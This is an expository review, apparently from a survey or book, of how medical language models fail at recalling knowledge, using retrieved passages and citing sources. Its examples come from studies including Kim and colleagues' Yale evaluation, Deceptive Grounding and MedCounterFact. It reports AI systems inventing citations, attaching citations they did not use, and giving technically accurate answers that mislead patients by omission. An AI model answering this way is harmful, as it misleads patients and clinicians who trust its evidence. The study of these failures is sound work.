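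The probes are weaker evidence than they seem for Jullien and colleagues' conclusion that the models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it. In a probe, the model reads the rule and judges whether it is true, while the main item requires the model to recall the rule unprompted. A medical student may recognise a contraindication on a list and still forget it when writing a prescription. Similarly, the high probe scores show that the models could recognise the rules, but not that they recalled them during the main task. Testing whether they did would require adding the rule to the main item, as Mohan and Karaletsos did with their mechanisms. Jullien and colleagues instead compared answers to two separate questions.

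The answer key is also open to dispute. Metformin may well lower this patient's blood sugar even though it is unsafe for her, so a doctor could defend "neutral". The items on proof have a similar problem. In one, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. The effect of a treatment *T* on an outcome *Y* is

E[*Y* | do(*T* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*T* = 0)]

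which is the average outcome if everyone were treated minus the average if no one were. A study with no comparison group says nothing about the second term, so the claim is unproven, not false. The paper's discussion accordingly treats "neutral" as correct, but its template for these items gives "contradiction" as the label. A model that reasoned well could have lost marks, depending on which label the scoring used.

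Some of the errors are failures of inference however the answers are marked. One response to the wound question claimed that 40% healing supports the statement, although models almost always agreed in the probe that a result without a comparison group proves nothing. The study shows convincingly that a model can accept a rule when asked about it and then fail to apply it. But each task had only ten items, so one badly worded item could shift a score by ten points. The figure of 0.25 is therefore a poor estimate of how often this happens in medicine.

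Both studies tested o3 and GPT-4o. With the facts supplied, o3 scored 0.95 on drug mechanisms, but it scored zero on the items about drug, dose and patient. In the mechanism questions, the model was told what had changed and asked about the effect, while in the metformin item it was given no hint that it should check kidney function. Much of the difference may come from having to notice which fact matters, a skill that is not clearly either "knowledge" or "reasoning".

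### Sorting errors by reading them

More commonly, experts read the model's wrong answers and label what went wrong. This method doesn't require running the model again and works on any kind of question, but the results depend heavily on the labels.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), one doctor read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had written for US medical licensing questions. Of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, 29 contained a reasoning error, 25 showed false or insufficient knowledge, and 17 misread the question. At least 20 of the 34 therefore had both a reasoning error and a knowledge error, and the doctor's labels don't identify which error caused the wrong answer. Four of the 16 chains that led to a correct answer also showed false or insufficient knowledge.

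An example from the same study suggests that knowledge is not always simply present or missing. In the question, a 9-year-old boy has leukaemia with a chromosome abnormality called t(9;22), and the model had to choose what most strongly suggests a poor outlook. With one prompt, InstructGPT wrote that children generally do better than adults, and correctly chose the abnormality. With another prompt, which differed only in the wording of the instruction to reason step by step, it wrote that children under ten are much more likely to relapse, and chose the boy's age.

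In *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model play specialists who discuss a question until they agree. *MedAgents* sorts the system's common errors into lack of medical knowledge, "mis-retrieval" of knowledge, inconsistency, and faulty chains of thought. Since the system fetched no documents, mis-retrieval must mean that the model retrieved the wrong fact from its training. On a sample of MedQA questions, having the "specialists" write separate analyses raised accuracy from 55% to 62% without any outside source. At least some of the facts needed to correct the earlier errors may therefore already have been in the model, although better reasoning could also explain the gain.

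Two later studies of small Qwen3 models seem to disagree about the main cause of error. Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, examined 50 of the 661 errors that a 4-billion-parameter model with retrieval made on practice questions for ambulance crews:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
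| Relevant passages used, but faulty reasoning | 42.4% |
| No relevant passage found, and the recalled knowledge led to a wrong answer | 20.3% |
| Relevant passage found, but the model used irrelevant material instead | 20.3% |
| Question misread | 15.3% |
| Model rejected all the options | 1.7% |

(These percentages fit a total of 59 labels, not 50, so some answers probably received more than one.) One question the model misread asked for the age cutoff for using a defibrillator "on a patient". The model took this to mean the minimum age of the person *operating* the device and answered 18 instead of 1.

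Reasoning errors are the largest group, but the model had already been given retrieved passages to help with the facts. With the same style of prompt, retrieval raised its score from 77.3% to 82.2%. The passages had presumably prevented some errors caused by missing knowledge before the sample was drawn, which would make reasoning errors a larger share of the rest. "Relevant" is also a loose standard, because a relevant passage can lack the deciding fact. If the model then recalls a false fact instead, a reader may well call the result faulty reasoning.

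Retrieval removed only about 22% of the errors here, while Mohan and Karaletsos removed 65% to 88% by supplying the mechanisms. One likely reason is that the search often failed to find the needed fact. Ge and colleagues had an AI judge check the top ten passages from an ordinary search on each of 100 questions. The judge found a passage that at least partly supported the answer for only 67 of them. A small gain from retrieval is therefore weak evidence that a model's errors come from faulty reasoning.

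In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, eleven doctors reviewed 75 answers in English, Italian and Spanish, noting whether each one ignored useful details, contained a medical mistake or contained a logical mistake. The paper concludes that limited medical knowledge is the main bottleneck. But its description of this problem includes trouble combining the patient's history, applying standard diagnostic protocols and using clinical judgement. Another team might well have classified all of these as reasoning problems. Because only one doctor reviewed each answer, the study also can't show whether two doctors would have chosen the same label.

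An experiment in the same paper suggests that the small models needed both knowledge and reasoning. The team trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on medical questions in three ways and averaged its accuracy over three exam sets. Training on questions and answers alone gave 51.6%. Adding written reasoning raised accuracy to 54.3%, and basing that reasoning on Wikipedia passages raised it by a similar amount, to 56.7%.

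### Reasoning failures in a hospital record

The exam studies tested models that are small or now old. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. The models worked as agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. They had to search a patient's electronic record, interpret what they found, place orders or prescriptions, and write a note. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks on average, but only 28% in all three attempts.

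Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and sorted them by the ability each was meant to test. On average, 50.4% of failed checkpoints were in clinical reasoning, 18.8% in carrying out actions, 18.4% in documentation and 12.4% in finding data. They therefore call clinical reasoning the main bottleneck.

This describes where the agents failed, not why. The reasoning checkpoints include choosing a treatment, calculating a stroke-risk score and applying diagnostic criteria, all of which depend on background knowledge. An agent with the wrong threshold for a diagnosis would fail a reasoning checkpoint even if its logic was perfect. The tools could search the patient's record but not medical literature, so the agents had to recall almost all their background knowledge. The "data retrieval" failures concern case facts, such as a missed blood test, so they don't show whether the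 agents' medical knowledge was correct. The 50.4% also depends on how many of the checkpoints test reasoning.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they were on the right track but left out something the checkpoint required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Opus 4.6 also got some facts about patients wrong. For example, it wrote that one patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug, although the record listed pantoprazole. Liu and colleagues think that the two models have similar clinical knowledge and that GPT-5.5 leads because it searches the record more thoroughly and applies that knowledge more consistently.

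That is plausible, but omissions are the hardest errors to trace to a cause. An agent may leave out a safety warning because it lacks the relevant fact, because it has the fact but fails to retrieve it, or because it rated the danger too minor to mention. Its note contains no false sentence for an expert to label. Rerunning the failed tasks with the relevant guideline in the prompt would at least show which omissions the added information can prevent.

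## What a retrieved passage or citation establishes

A model can use a guideline placed in its prompt, but it may also ignore the guideline, misread it, or apply it to a patient it does not cover. A citation in the answer does not rule out these errors, so a reader has to open the source to check for them.

Six questions decide what a citation is worth. Each example below fails the question it stands under and passes the ones before it.

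1. *Does the source exist?* A model can make up a journal article, complete with authors and a title.
2. *Is it relevant?* Someone asks whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returns a real page about Poison Ivy, the comic-book villain.
3. *Did the model use it?* A textbook passage explains that cisplatin cross-links DNA. The model writes this from memory and attaches the passage afterwards.
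4. *Does it support the claim?* A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would conclude that it states or implies the claim. Asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, a model draws on several studies that used 400 mg as the standard dose, and answers that 400 mg is the safest. The studies used that dose without showing that it was the safest.
5. *Does it apply?* The passage has to concern the same drug, disease, patient group and outcome as the claim. A model finds a passage that gives 25 ng/mL as the upper limit for the hormone prolactin, and calls a level of 28 abnormal. The passage does give that limit, but for a different context from the one in the question.
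6. *Is the claim true?* In the 1990s, a reader could find many real papers concluding that hormone therapy after the menopause protects women from heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found no such protection from the combined therapy it tested.

The poison ivy, Advil and prolactin cases come from real model answers that Kim and colleagues examined. Often, a citation fails an early question even though the claim itself is true.

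### The Yale-led evaluation

Kim and colleagues, a team led from the Yale School of Medicine, examined at which stage retrieval goes wrong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 exam-style cases, each with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The retriever supplied 16 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, StatPearls and clinical guidelines.

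Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements. They compared every passage with the "must-have" statements that a correct answer needs (30,800 judgements) and matched the models' references to the passages (26,032). They also marked each statement in the answers true or false (15,970) and checked whether each answer contained the must-have statements (7,700).

The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it at least partly supported a must-have statement, which is stricter than being on the right subject. By this standard, 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam cases). For 31% of all questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered only a third of the must-have statements.

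The models also chose badly from the passages they received. Each question came with about 3.5 relevant passages on average. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Both models also cited sources that were not among the passages they were given. These made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's citations and 37.8% of Llama's. The team searched for these sources online and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's, which is about 1% of all GPT-4o's citations and 29% of all Llama's.

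With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statement fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Counted by statement, the falls were only 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points. The two measures differ so much because the answers averaged about 20 statements each. If every statement had an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be

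0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The six-point fall amounts to 12 answers out of 200, so chance may explain part of it. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were false (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.51). But the same expert marked all four answers to a question, so a strict marker was equally strict with and without retrieval. This is good evidence that retrieval did not help these two models on these questions, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

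The experts' labels also make it possible to compare statements by the kind of evidence the model cited for them:

| What the model cited | True statements, GPT-4o | True statements, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A source that was not among the passages | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o's statements were nearly always true whether or not the cited passage was relevant, presumably because the model was recalling the facts and adding citations to them. A reader therefore learns little from the citation about whether such a statement is true. Llama's error rate, however, more than doubled, from 6.2% to 14.5%, when it cited irrelevant passages. This doesn't prove that relevant passages prevented errors, because common topics are easier to recall correctly and relevant passages about them are easier to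 find.

Retrieval also caused Llama to leave out some must-have statements. When no passage supported a statement, Llama covered it 51.3% of the time without retrieval and 44.8% with it. Llama could apparently recall some of these facts but dropped them because the passages did not mention them. When a passage supported the statement and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. GPT-4o's coverage changed in the same directions, but by less.

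Retrieved passages can change how a model interprets a question. Without retrieval, both models answered a question about how long this year's flu usually lasts by giving the length of a patient's illness. With retrieval, they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the passages contained figures for whole populations.

### Filtering the passages and rewriting the query

One of the two fixes Kim and colleagues tried is a filter that discards irrelevant passages before the model reads them. Off-the-shelf models did this poorly, so the team trained Llama on the experts' relevance labels. Even so, about 41% of the passages the trained filter keeps are irrelevant, and it discards about a third of the relevant passages.

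In the other repair, the model drafts an answer and the system searches with the draft instead of the question. On MedQA, this raised the share of passages the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. A draft usually names the diagnosis or drug that an exam case leaves unnamed, which would explain the improvement. But a wrong draft could lead the system to retrieve evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

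These are Llama's scores on five tests with 32 passages per question. MMLU is the easier test that preceded MMLU-Pro.

| Test | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The biggest gain the team reports is 12 points on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval accounts for 9.2 of those points. The repairs helped much more on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval lowered the score. With both repairs, Llama gained 6.8 points there over no retrieval, and 9.0 points when it received 16 passages instead of 32. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three tests, where it already scored at least 86%.

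### Where retrieval reduces errors

Other studies have found large benefits. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked small models 59 questions about 11 guideline documents from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 35% to 71% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 33% to 69%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 50% to 54%. *RAG-X* also cites a meta-analysis of biomedical studies that found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, that would raise accuracy to about 67%.

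*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three more experiments. Wada and colleagues asked a model running on local computers about contrast media, the substances that make organs show up on scans. The model invented some answers without retrieval and none with it. In public health, Xu and colleagues used retrieval to cut invented answers by more than 40%. But when Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three commercial models about antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, retrieval made two of them less accurate and left the third's accuracy about the same.

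Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well the questions matched the documents. The guideline questions ask what a small set of documents recommends, and those documents contain the answers. Kim and colleagues searched millions of documents for answers to questions written without those documents in mind. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since preventing endocarditis is also a narrow subject with published guidelines.

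The scoring method can also determine whether retrieval appears to help. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), which describes systems that turn health records into summaries for patients, at first compared each claim only with the patient's record. A correct definition of "HRV" (heart rate variability) taken from a retrieved glossary counted as unsupported because the record did not contain it. When retrieved text also counted as support, retrieval's effect on faithfulness became mostly positive or neutral, but its effect on omissions remained mixed.

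### Correct answers without evidence

A system can answer correctly even when its search fails, because the model may recall what the search did not find. Sivakumar and colleagues' best system answered 42 of the 59 guideline questions correctly (71%), but its search found a passage containing the answer for only 34 (57.6%). It therefore gave at least 8 correct answers without such a passage.

To look more closely, they had an AI judge score how well each answer kept to the passages. They then sorted the 59 answers by that score and by whether the passages contained the correct answer:

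| | Answer keeps to the passages | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the correct answer | "Effective use": 49.2% | "Information blindness": 8.5% |
| Passages lack the correct answer | "Lucky guess": 33.9% | "Correct rejection": about 8.5% |

Sivakumar and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that a third of the answers were right by luck. The "effective use" and "lucky guess" categories together contain 49 answers, but only 42 answers were correct, so at least 7 of the 49 were wrong. The number of correct answers without evidence is between 8 and 25.

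The test for whether a passage contains the answer is also crude. It checks for the same words or a sentence with a similar vector, so it can miss a passage that implies the answer in different terms. Some of the "lucky" answers may therefore have had support. The AI judge, by contrast, seems to have overestimated support. It gave the answers an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for keeping to the passages, although the passages apparently lacked the correct answer to 42% of the questions. Such a high score is weak evidence that the system retrieved the information it needed.

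*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) distinguishes contextual grounding, in which a model bases its answer on the text it receives, from reference attribution. Attribution is more demanding because each factual statement must be linked to a source that supports it. Ordinary RAG aims at grounding but does not guarantee attribution, since a model often merges several passages without marking which fact came from where.

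A model may cite a passage that supports its claim without having taken the claim from that passage. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), finding out would require understanding the model's internal processes. A rough substitute is to delete the passage and ask the question again. If the claim disappears, the model probably depended on the passage, but if it stays, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have used the passage even though it could produce the claim without it.

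For a doctor checking one claim, it doesn't matter much whether the model used the cited passage or added the citation afterwards, because a passage that supports the claim is good evidence either way. It matters more to a hospital that plans to keep its system current by replacing old guidelines with new ones. If the model writes from memory and then adds citations, it may keep giving the old blood-pressure threshold while citing the new guideline.

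### Real citations that do not support the claim

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked whether citations exist and whether they support their claims. Three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, worked as agents with ten biomedical search tools to answer unsettled research questions. Jeong chose such questions because a model that has seen a known answer may repeat the source that usually accompanies it.

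Only about 35 of the agents' 4,863 citations (0.7%) pointed to sources that did not exist, but many of the real ones were no more useful to the reader. GLM-5.1 judged the citations by comparing each cited record's title and abstract with the claim. Claude Opus 4.7 then repeated the comparison as a second judge.

| Model that wrote the citations | No support | No support, second judge | Partial support | Full support | Real citations |
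|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 3,342 |
| Qwen3.6 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% | 1,210 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 97 |
| All three | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 4,649 |

In one answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, but the article number it gave belongs to an eye study with no mention of vaccines. Jeong suspects that such a citation is more dangerous than an invented one, because the link works and looks like proof. That is plausible but untested, and anyone who opened this link would see the mistake at once. The mistake would be much harder to notice if the link led to a paper on the right drug with a slightly different finding.

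The 15.9% figure depends on who judges the citations and how much of a claim each one must support. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did, and medical experts have not yet checked the verdicts. A judge that reads only the abstract could miss support later in the paper, but the rate was similar, at 16.1%, when the judge read the full text of 149 papers. If a citation has to support the whole claim, more than 60% of these citations fail.

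An AI model wrote the benchmark's reference answers. Nearly all the papers they cite exist, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations do not support the claim they are attached to. Jeong therefore does not use these answers as an answer key. Doing so would reward models for reproducing bad citations.

People also miscite sources. *Med-V1* (2026) presents a small model for comparing claims with sources and applies it to about 57,000 pairs of claims and citations from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. The model flagged enough apparent contradictions for the researchers to draw a sample of 100 for closer study. A system can therefore quote a guideline and its footnote word for word and still pass on a citation that was wrong in the original.

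### Evidence about the wrong drug

Suppose a doctor asks about a newly approved migraine drug, and the search returns a trial of an older drug of the same class. The model copies the results accurately and cites the trial, but presents the results as evidence for the new drug. A program that compares the numbers with the passage won't detect this error, because the numbers match.

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) measured how often 13 models attribute a result to the wrong drug, the error named in its title. Under the conditions most likely to provoke the error, the rate ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra medical training were among the worst, reaching 86.7%, so such training evidently does not teach a model to keep track of which drug a result belongs to.

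When the clinical evidence about specific drugs was also removed from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing results to the wrong drug. In all the remaining failures, they invented evidence instead of saying they had none. A model that lacks evidence about a drug seems to use another drug's evidence if the documents contain any, and to make evidence up if they don't.

The high rates come from a test designed to cause the error. In a RAG system already in use, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error for 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, which have fewer documents to find and for which a search is more likely to return documents about a similar drug. These lower rates are a better guide to ordinary use, though they describe only one system.

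The proposed remedy adds a check that the drug in the question, *x*, is the same as the drug in the cited passage, *y*. An ordinary check passes the claim if the passage contains the result. The added check has to take *x* from the question, because the sentence in the answer already has the wrong drug attached to the result. Compared with human judgements, 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors, and it caught 98.7% of the errors. If it did equally well on the 740 pairs, it would find about 57 of the 58 errors and raise about two false alarms.

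It can be difficult to tell whether two names refer to the same drug. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes an attempt to find research abstracts by matching drug names against an index. The search found two abstracts for the cancer drug trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, partly because the index covered few brand and generic variants. A check that compared names letter by letter would treat the brand name Keytruda and the generic name pembrolizumab as different drugs and reject good evidence.

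Merging names too freely causes the opposite problem. In the system from *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026), which uses a standard list of medical terms called MeSH, "omega-3 fatty acids" and "polyunsaturated fatty acids" fall under one heading. Omega-6 fats are also polyunsaturated, so a check that relied on this heading could accept an omega-6 trial as evidence about fish oil.

Evidence about a related drug can be worth citing. The trial of pantoprazole is relevant to whether omeprazole causes fractures, but the answer should make clear that the patients took pantoprazole.

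### A true number for the wrong outcome

A result can concern the right treatment and the right disease and still answer a different question. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, found an example while testing AI systems that carry out meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. One of the trials, SELECT2, compared two treatments for large strokes. One group had the clot removed through a blood vessel in addition to medical therapy, and the other had medical therapy alone. The trial report gives deaths at two points:

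| Deaths in SELECT2 | Clot removal plus medical therapy | Medical therapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) |
| By 90 days | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |

The task called for deaths at 90 days. OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose agent, supplied hospital deaths instead, and its final report still listed them under the 90-day heading. Checking the numbers against the source would not have caught the error, since they all appeared there, and neither would checking the name of the treatment, which was correct.

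The harm this does depends on how the figures are used. The ratio of the first group's death rate to the second's is 0.93 in both rows, so a meta-analysis that pools such ratios would hardly change. But a family asking about the patient's chances would hear that about a quarter of patients die within 90 days, when the true figure is about two fifths.

Xie and colleagues try to prevent such errors by defining each result they want as

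*t* = (*κ*, *p*, *o*, *τ*, *a*)

where *κ* is the comparison, *p* the population, *o* the outcome, *τ* the time point and *a* the conditions of the analysis. A number from a trial counts only if it matches on all five. The hospital deaths match on the comparison but fail on the outcome and the time point. This is a more exact version of the question whether a source applies, and it would suit answers to single clinical questions as well. Their system did choose the correct row for SELECT2.

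The system also links its outputs to places in the source documents, and the link led to a valid place for 95.7% of the numbers it extracted. Xie and colleagues note that a valid link does not show that the text supports the judgement. In an experiment that supports this point, they removed some of the system's programmed rules and left those decisions to the model. The system then found slightly more of the evidence that human reviewers had marked for judging bias in trials (52.8% instead of 50.9%), but it recognised only 15.4% of the high-risk cases, compared with 69.2% before.

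### Well-supported claims that are false

The hormone therapy papers were real, relevant and about the right patients, and their conclusion was that the treatment protected the heart. Comparing the claim with the papers could not have shown that this conclusion was wrong. Retrieved text may also be out of date or false, and a claim that matches it will still pass the support check.

Reading more papers does not always help, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a benefit than one that finds nothing (publication bias). A system that treats published studies as a fair sample of all the studies done will grow more confident of a benefit as it reads more papers, even for a drug that does nothing. *When More Evidence Hurts* makes this argument about automated searches for the effects of treatments, and proposes that a system should account for this effect when deciding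 whether to stop searching. The well-known treatments in its data had about twice as much evidence as the others, so the problem is likely to be worst for the treatments whose results doctors would be most inclined to trust.

### Accurate sentences that mislead

Every sentence in an answer can pass all six questions, and the answer can still leave the reader with a false belief. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who searches "should i get double mastectomy" because of breast cancer. The answer stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer coming back. That is true, but the cited page also says that the operation is no more preventive than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations.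 A reader who sees only the patients' reasons will naturally assume that the operation does what they choose it for.

Their argument rests on an old observation about conversation, from the philosopher Paul Grice among others. Listeners expect a speaker to mention whatever matters for the listener's purpose, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. A doctor who lists the complications of an operation knows that the patient is probably deciding whether to have it, so the doctor will add how rare they are. Search systems tend to answer the literal question, and they treat a source as a collection of separate facts, regardless of what its author meant to convey.

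Wong and colleagues ran 178 searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, two services that write answers from web pages. Some searches were about 13 disputed diagnoses, conditions that many doctors doubt are real. When the search was just the name of the diagnosis, both services always mentioned the dispute. When the search asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. The services could evidently find the information, but sometimes left it out because the search was worded as if the condition were real.

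Other searches asked why each of 28 medical procedures is safe, or why it is dangerous. The team compared the pages cited in the two answers using the Jaccard similarity,

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of pages that both answers cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. At 0.16, two answers with ten citations each would share only about three. Even when both answers cited the same page, they took different parts of it, so a balanced page could supply evidence for either view. These figures would mean more with a baseline, because two neutral wordings of one question would also bring up somewhat different pages.

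When asked about a procedure's complications, Google gave figures on how common they were in only 4% of searches and Perplexity in 5%. Google mentioned the procedure's benefits in only 6% of searches and Perplexity in 10%, even where the underlying pages stressed the benefits and described the risks as minimal.

One could defend the services for answering the question asked, since a system that guesses at hidden motives will sometimes guess wrong or bury the answer under caveats. This defence is reasonable for questions about complications, where the user may already have heard about the benefits from a doctor, but much weaker for disputed diagnoses, because almost anyone looking up a condition's symptoms would find it relevant that the condition may not exist. Wong and colleagues studied the answers, not their readers, so it is unknown how many patients come away with a false belief or act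 on it. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, with spot checks by the team, and both services have changed since the study.

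## When the model's memory and the retrieved evidence disagree

A model can often answer a medical question from memory before it reads any passages. If a passage then contradicts that answer, the model has to keep the recalled fact, adopt the retrieved one, or find a way to decide between them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context–memory conflict, where "context" means the text in the prompt. Documents can also contradict one another, and a model's memory can be inconsistent, as when InstructGPT gave two different answers about the boy with leukaemia.

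Either side of a context–memory conflict may be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | The model recalls the European threshold for high blood pressure, and the search returns the American one. Each is correct in its own place. | The model recalls that hormone therapy does not protect the heart, and the search returns a paper from the 1990s that says it does. |
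| **Memory wrong** | The model recalls the old American threshold, and the search returns the current guideline. | The model recalls that cisplatin works through free radicals, and the search returns a web page that says it blocks the proteasome. |

A system that always follows the retrieved document, or always follows its memory, gives a wrong answer when only the other source is right. If both are wrong, the system has to search again or decline to answer. Both can be right when medical guidance differs between countries, and the system then has to determine which country the patient is in.

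When memory and documents conflict, each may be right about equally often. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which they conflicted in 19.2% of cases, with memory right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the documents in 52.6%. Always following the documents would therefore cause errors in 0.192 × 0.474 ≈ 9.1% of all cases, and always following memory in 0.192 × 0.526 ≈ 10.1%. Choosing the better rule would prevent about one error per hundred cases, while resolving every conflict correctly would prevent about nine more. The balance will vary with the model and the document collection, but a fixed rule is unlikely to do well.

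### Which side models take

Experiments outside medicine differ widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their recalled answer 47% of the time when the passage had a swapped name. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage 96% of the time when it argued fluently for the false answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

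The style of the evidence matters too. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models preferred outside text to their own memory. In one of them, false information was especially persuasive when it had the formal style of a scientific reference. This is a concern in medicine, where nearly all retrieved documents are written in that style.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the prompt when their confidence is low, though a small change in the order of the passages can change which one they use. This would be sensible if confidence tracked accuracy, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt was least likely to alter models' answers about facts that change over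 time or that people dispute. If the same holds for treatment guidelines, models will be hard to correct on the very facts that retrieval is supposed to update.

### Trials of bowling balls and heroin

Mo and colleagues tested how models respond to medical evidence that is plainly absurd. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, in which experts pool the results of trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with an alternative, and comes with the reports of the relevant randomised trials. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left everything else alone, including the results. There were four kinds of replacement:

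- **Made-up words**, such as "blirbex", about which a model can have no prior knowledge.
- **Other medical treatments**, such as insulin or penicillin, usually for a condition they don't treat.
- **Everyday objects**, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card.
- **Toxic substances**, such as mustard gas or heroin, with the words "toxic dose" added where an overdose can kill.

This produced 809 altered questions. The team gave them to nine models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

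The team used two measures. The Uncertain rate is the share of answers that are "uncertain". The Evidence Adherence rate is the share that match the experts' answer about the *real* treatment:

EA = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ]

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer to altered question *i*, *a*ᵢ is the experts' answer to the original, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high rate means that the model read the trials competently and treated the bowling ball as a medicine, so higher is not better. The measure is also easy to misread in the other direction. The experts' answer was "no difference" for 46.3% of the questions, so a model that gave this answer every time, on the grounds that bowling balls don't cure anything, would have an adherence rate of 46.3%. The informative comparison is with the same model's answers about the real treatments.

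Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, which suggests that they sometimes recognised the problem. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real treatments, for all four kinds of replacement. They were hardly more doubtful about poisons than about made-up words. For the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Mo and colleagues also measured the probability of each answer before the model wrote anything. Adding the reports moved most of the probability to one answer and left almost none on "uncertain".

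Sceptical instructions helped only a little. One prompt told the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not. Even with this prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the Uncertain rate by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Asking the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Neither the larger models nor the one with extra medical training did better than the small models.

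The models' written reasoning occasionally showed awareness that something was wrong. An AI judge, whose labels matched human labels on 90% of a sample of 70, sorted the reasoning into three groups. The first group contained outright objections, such as a response that described cocaine as toxic, ruled it out as part of HIV treatment, and cast doubt on the whole article. The second contained attempts to explain the oddity away, such as the suggestion that "SIM card" meant some flat and possibly absorbable material. The third showed no sign of awareness, as in a plan to subtract the percentage in the standard group from the percentage in the "ladder" group. Outright objections were uncommon without the trial reports and almost disappeared with them. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses with reports showed no sign of awareness.

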